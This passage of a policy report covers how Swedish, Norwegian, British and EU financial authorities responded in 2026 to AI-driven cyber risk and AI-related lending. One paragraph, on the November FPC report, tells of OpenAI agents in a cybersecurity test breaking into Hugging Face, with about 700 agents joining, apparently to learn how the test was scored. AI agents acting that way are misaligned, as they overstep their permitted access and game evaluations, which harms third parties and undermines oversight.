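Two Swedish authorities began before the ESRB published its warning. The Riksbank said in its May financial stability report that frontier AI models increased the risk of cyberattacks. On 1 July the two authorities urged financial firms to take note of new recommendations from Sweden's National Cyber Security Centre, according to the Riksbank's *The financial sector is urged to take note* (2026). The recommendations have one part for policymakers and managers and another with detailed technical advice. Olof Sandstedt, who heads the Riksbank's financial stability department, said AI was a management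 issue as much as a technical one. Managers decide whether to pay to replace old systems that technical staff may know are dangerous.

On 7 July, in Finansinspektionen's *ESRB warns of vulnerabilities in the financial system*, the two authorities jointly called on Swedish firms to prioritise finding, managing and reducing these risks. "Companies need to assume that disruptions will occur," said Johan Almenberg, Finansinspektionen's director-general. He wanted them to build up their operational resilience and said this was also a priority for his supervisors.

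Erik Thedéen, the Riksbank's governor, welcomed a warning at EU level because the risks often cross borders, though he considered the problem global. A bank in a country as small as Sweden can follow all the national advice and still depend on an American cloud company and on software from a dozen other countries. Thedéen also saw significant opportunities in AI for the financial sector.

The Swedish call is similar in content to the ECB's letter but much weaker in form, with no deadline or request for plans. Outsiders will therefore find it hard to tell whether firms have responded. Finansinspektionen can still check during its normal supervision, and DORA applies in Sweden as it does in the euro area.

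Norway is outside the EU, but its central bank and its supervisor, Finanstilsynet, take part in the ESRB. Both supported the warning, according to Norges Bank's *The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warns against frontier AI models* (2026). They were more specific than the Swedish authorities about patching, telling firms to keep enough capacity to install many security updates and to control outsourced systems as well as their own. Norway's financial trade body had issued advice on the new AI models on 24 April, and its national security authority followed on 12 May. Like Sweden, Norway relied on ordinary supervision to check what firms did.

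### Guidance and testing in Britain

The Treasury, the Bank and the FCA issued their joint statement on 15 May, almost eight weeks before the ECB's letter. Insurance Journal reported that they told firms to plan for the new models and reduce the risks, which they said threatened customers and fair markets as well as financial stability. The Cross Market Operational Resilience Group, in which British financial firms and authorities work together, published guidance in June.

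Buch attached a list of 13 documents to her letter as further reading for euro area banks. Five were British, including the joint statement and the June guidance, and only two came from EU bodies. A bank that works in both London and Frankfurt can therefore prepare for both regulators at once.

British regulators rely more on rules about results, and the joint statement did not ask firms for a plan by a fixed date. Since March 2025, banks have had to show that they can keep disruption to each important service within limits that they set themselves. For example, a bank might decide that customers must be able to make payments again within a day. If AI makes attacks faster, the limit stays the same and the bank has to improve its defences or recovery to meet it. These rules adapt well to new technology, but only if the bank and its regulator test against a realistic attack.

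The Bank of England said in July that it and the Prudential Regulation Authority would soon consult on how firms manage cyber and technology risk. The consultation will do little about attacks in the next few months, because it comes before any rule change and firms normally get time to adjust afterwards.

Testing could help sooner. In a cyber stress test, firms work through an imagined attack and explain how they would restore their services. Breeden told MPs in April that the Bank was working to add AI to its cyber exercises. A useful AI scenario would be harder than an ordinary one. Attackers might enter many banks on the same day through an unknown flaw, while a shared supplier had too few engineers to help them all. Buch suggested similar exercises to euro area banks, covering fast, large-scale attacks and the loss of a cloud service.

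The FPC also asked in July whether firms could still recover from the most destructive attacks. A bank can usually restart its computers after a crash, but if attackers have altered account records and hidden in the backups, it may have to rebuild its systems and work out which records are correct before it can restore customers' access.

### Keeping a stricken bank's services running

Breeden's idea of one bank temporarily standing in for another is meant for this situation. Suppose a bank with five million customers goes offline for two weeks, and a second bank agrees to pay each of them up to £100 a week for food and travel. The second bank might have to pay out £500 million a week. It would also need a recent list of the first bank's customers, a way to identify them, and someone to cover its losses. If 2% of the money went to people who didn't have it in their accounts, the loss would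 be £10 million a week.

The authorities would have to agree on all this beforehand, because during an attack the affected bank might be unable to produce a reliable list, and the other bank might hesitate to connect to a compromised network. The stand-in must also still be running, so the arrangement would not protect customers if, for example, both banks used the same cloud company and that company failed.

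Breeden's other suggestion, a completely separate backup for each key firm, avoids some of these problems but costs more. A limited service for essential payments seems the better place to start, because customers can wait a week for a mortgage decision but need to buy food sooner. By early December the Bank had not announced a decision on either idea.

### Which EU laws apply, and when

The EU has three laws that bear on the problem, and some of their duties begin later than the danger:

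| Law | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Financial firms manage technology risk, test for weaknesses and report major incidents | Since January 2025 |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models assess and reduce serious risks | Since August 2025 |
| AI Act: high-risk uses | Companies meet extra requirements for uses such as judging who can repay a loan | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
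| Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of digital products design them securely and repair vulnerabilities | Fully from December 2027 |

An amendment to the AI Act that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses to their current dates, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The delay has little effect on cyberattacks, but it matters more for the danger that Tobias Adrian of the IMF described, in which many banks let similar AI agents decide who gets a loan. Banks could automate a lot of lending before the duties begin, although ordinary banking rules would still apply to those loans.

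The duties on developers of general-purpose models are more relevant to hacking. They can lead a company to test a model's cyber skills and protect its weights from theft, but they won't restrain a criminal who already has a capable open-weight model.

The Cyber Resilience Act should help with the underlying problem, because it puts duties on the companies that write faulty software as well as on the banks that have to patch it. Since September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are already using. But most of the Act does not apply until 17 months after the ESRB's warning, and then mainly to products that reach the market after that date. Banks will keep using older products for years, and the Act does not cover programs that banks write for themselves.

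The EU therefore depends largely on DORA for the period that worries the ESRB most. The law is broad enough to cover faster patching, better tests and checks on suppliers. Its weakness is that its duties are general, so supervisors have to turn them into specific demands and make firms meet them. The ECB has started to do this for large banks.

### Follow-up in the autumn

Andrew Bailey is governor of the Bank of England and chair of the Financial Stability Board. At the start of September he warned that AI models were getting better at exploiting vulnerabilities, and that concentrated and closely linked investments could lead to a fall in markets, according to TechRadar's *Bank of England head warns AI threatens financial stability*. The Financial Stability Board cannot give orders to banks, and its review of leveraged trading in government bonds was still about information, which comes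 before any limits.

Regulation Tomorrow (2026) noted that the ESRB had promised to reassess the cyber threat every quarter and had asked the operators of important payment and settlement systems to review their defences thoroughly. An attack on one of these systems is the most convincing route to a crisis that the ESRB described, but the ECB's October deadline applied only to banks.

In its November report, the FPC said cyber and operational risks had become a more prominent threat to financial stability. The Bank of England cited better AI agents and open-weight models, and recent incidents that showed how hard it is to control agents, including groups of them. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test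 was scored.

Such an incident differs from a typical cyberattack because no criminal or hostile state ordered it. A bank that gives AI agents access to its systems could face a similar problem from inside. Buch had asked banks to consider internal threats and the risks of their own AI use, but most of the advice issued over the summer was about keeping outsiders out. She also recommended limiting what each program and employee can access, which would help against both internal and external threats.

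### Why regulators did less about leverage and debt

In July the FPC told investors and lenders to understand the size and concentration of their exposures. The Prudential Regulation Authority was also examining complex deals in which banks pay investors to cover some of the losses if loans go bad. These steps may uncover problems, but they do not stop a hedge fund from borrowing more against AI shares or a lender from financing another data centre.

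The Bank was also running its second "system-wide exploratory scenario", this time on private markets, which include private credit. In it, the Bank checks whether firms' plans for an imagined crisis are compatible, which no single firm could find out by itself. For example, if ten funds each plan to borrow £1 billion from a bank that would lend only £4 billion in total, at least six of them will not get all the money they expect.

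The Bank came closest to a new limit in its work on gilt repo, for which it had proposed reforms by late autumn, Hedgeweek reported. The reforms would not directly limit borrowing against AI shares.

Regulators had some good reasons to hold back. They could not know whether AI companies would earn enough to justify their share prices, and a limit based on a wrong guess could have stopped useful investment. The borrowers and many of the lenders are American, so British or European limits might have moved the lending elsewhere. In July the Bank also found little evidence that AI borrowing was making it harder for other companies to raise money.

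European banks had lent fairly little directly to AI companies. The ECB put the amount at about €62 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or 1.2% of euro area banks' lending commitments to companies. Losing a fifth of it would cost them about €12 billion, spread over the whole banking system. The ECB thought stress at AI companies and in private credit could still reach banks through investment funds and wider markets, and said it was watching these links closely.

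The estimate leaves out indirect lending, including loans through special purpose vehicles, and loans to some data centres that official statistics class as property. These are among the main ways of financing AI infrastructure. If the missing loans were twice the amount the ECB counted, the total would be €186 billion, or about 3.6% of commitments. Most banks could probably cope with that too, but supervisors need to know which banks hold the loans.

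Waiting is risky because limits on borrowing are easiest to introduce when investors don't need to borrow much. Raising haircuts during a crash would force funds to find cash or sell assets, which regulators want to avoid. In November the Bank of England still considered hedge fund leverage high by historical standards, so even then a sudden limit could have forced some funds to sell. Regulators could reduce that risk by phasing in minimum standards while the gilt repo market is working well.

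Regulators could also act through the banks that lend to hedge funds, wherever the funds are based. In March 2021 Archegos, an American investment firm, collapsed after borrowing heavily from several banks to bet on a few shares. The banks lost more than $10 billion, and each knew little about what the others had lent. A bank supervisor could demand larger safety margins on concentrated bets on chipmakers without deciding whether their shares are too expensive.

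Better reporting would be a more modest step. The Bank and the ECB could agree on one definition of AI lending that includes financing vehicles, leases and guarantees, and ask large banks and insurers to report their totals. This would take work, and some lenders might not know their totals at first. But it would not stop any investment, and regulators would know which banks and insurers to check if a large data centre company failed.
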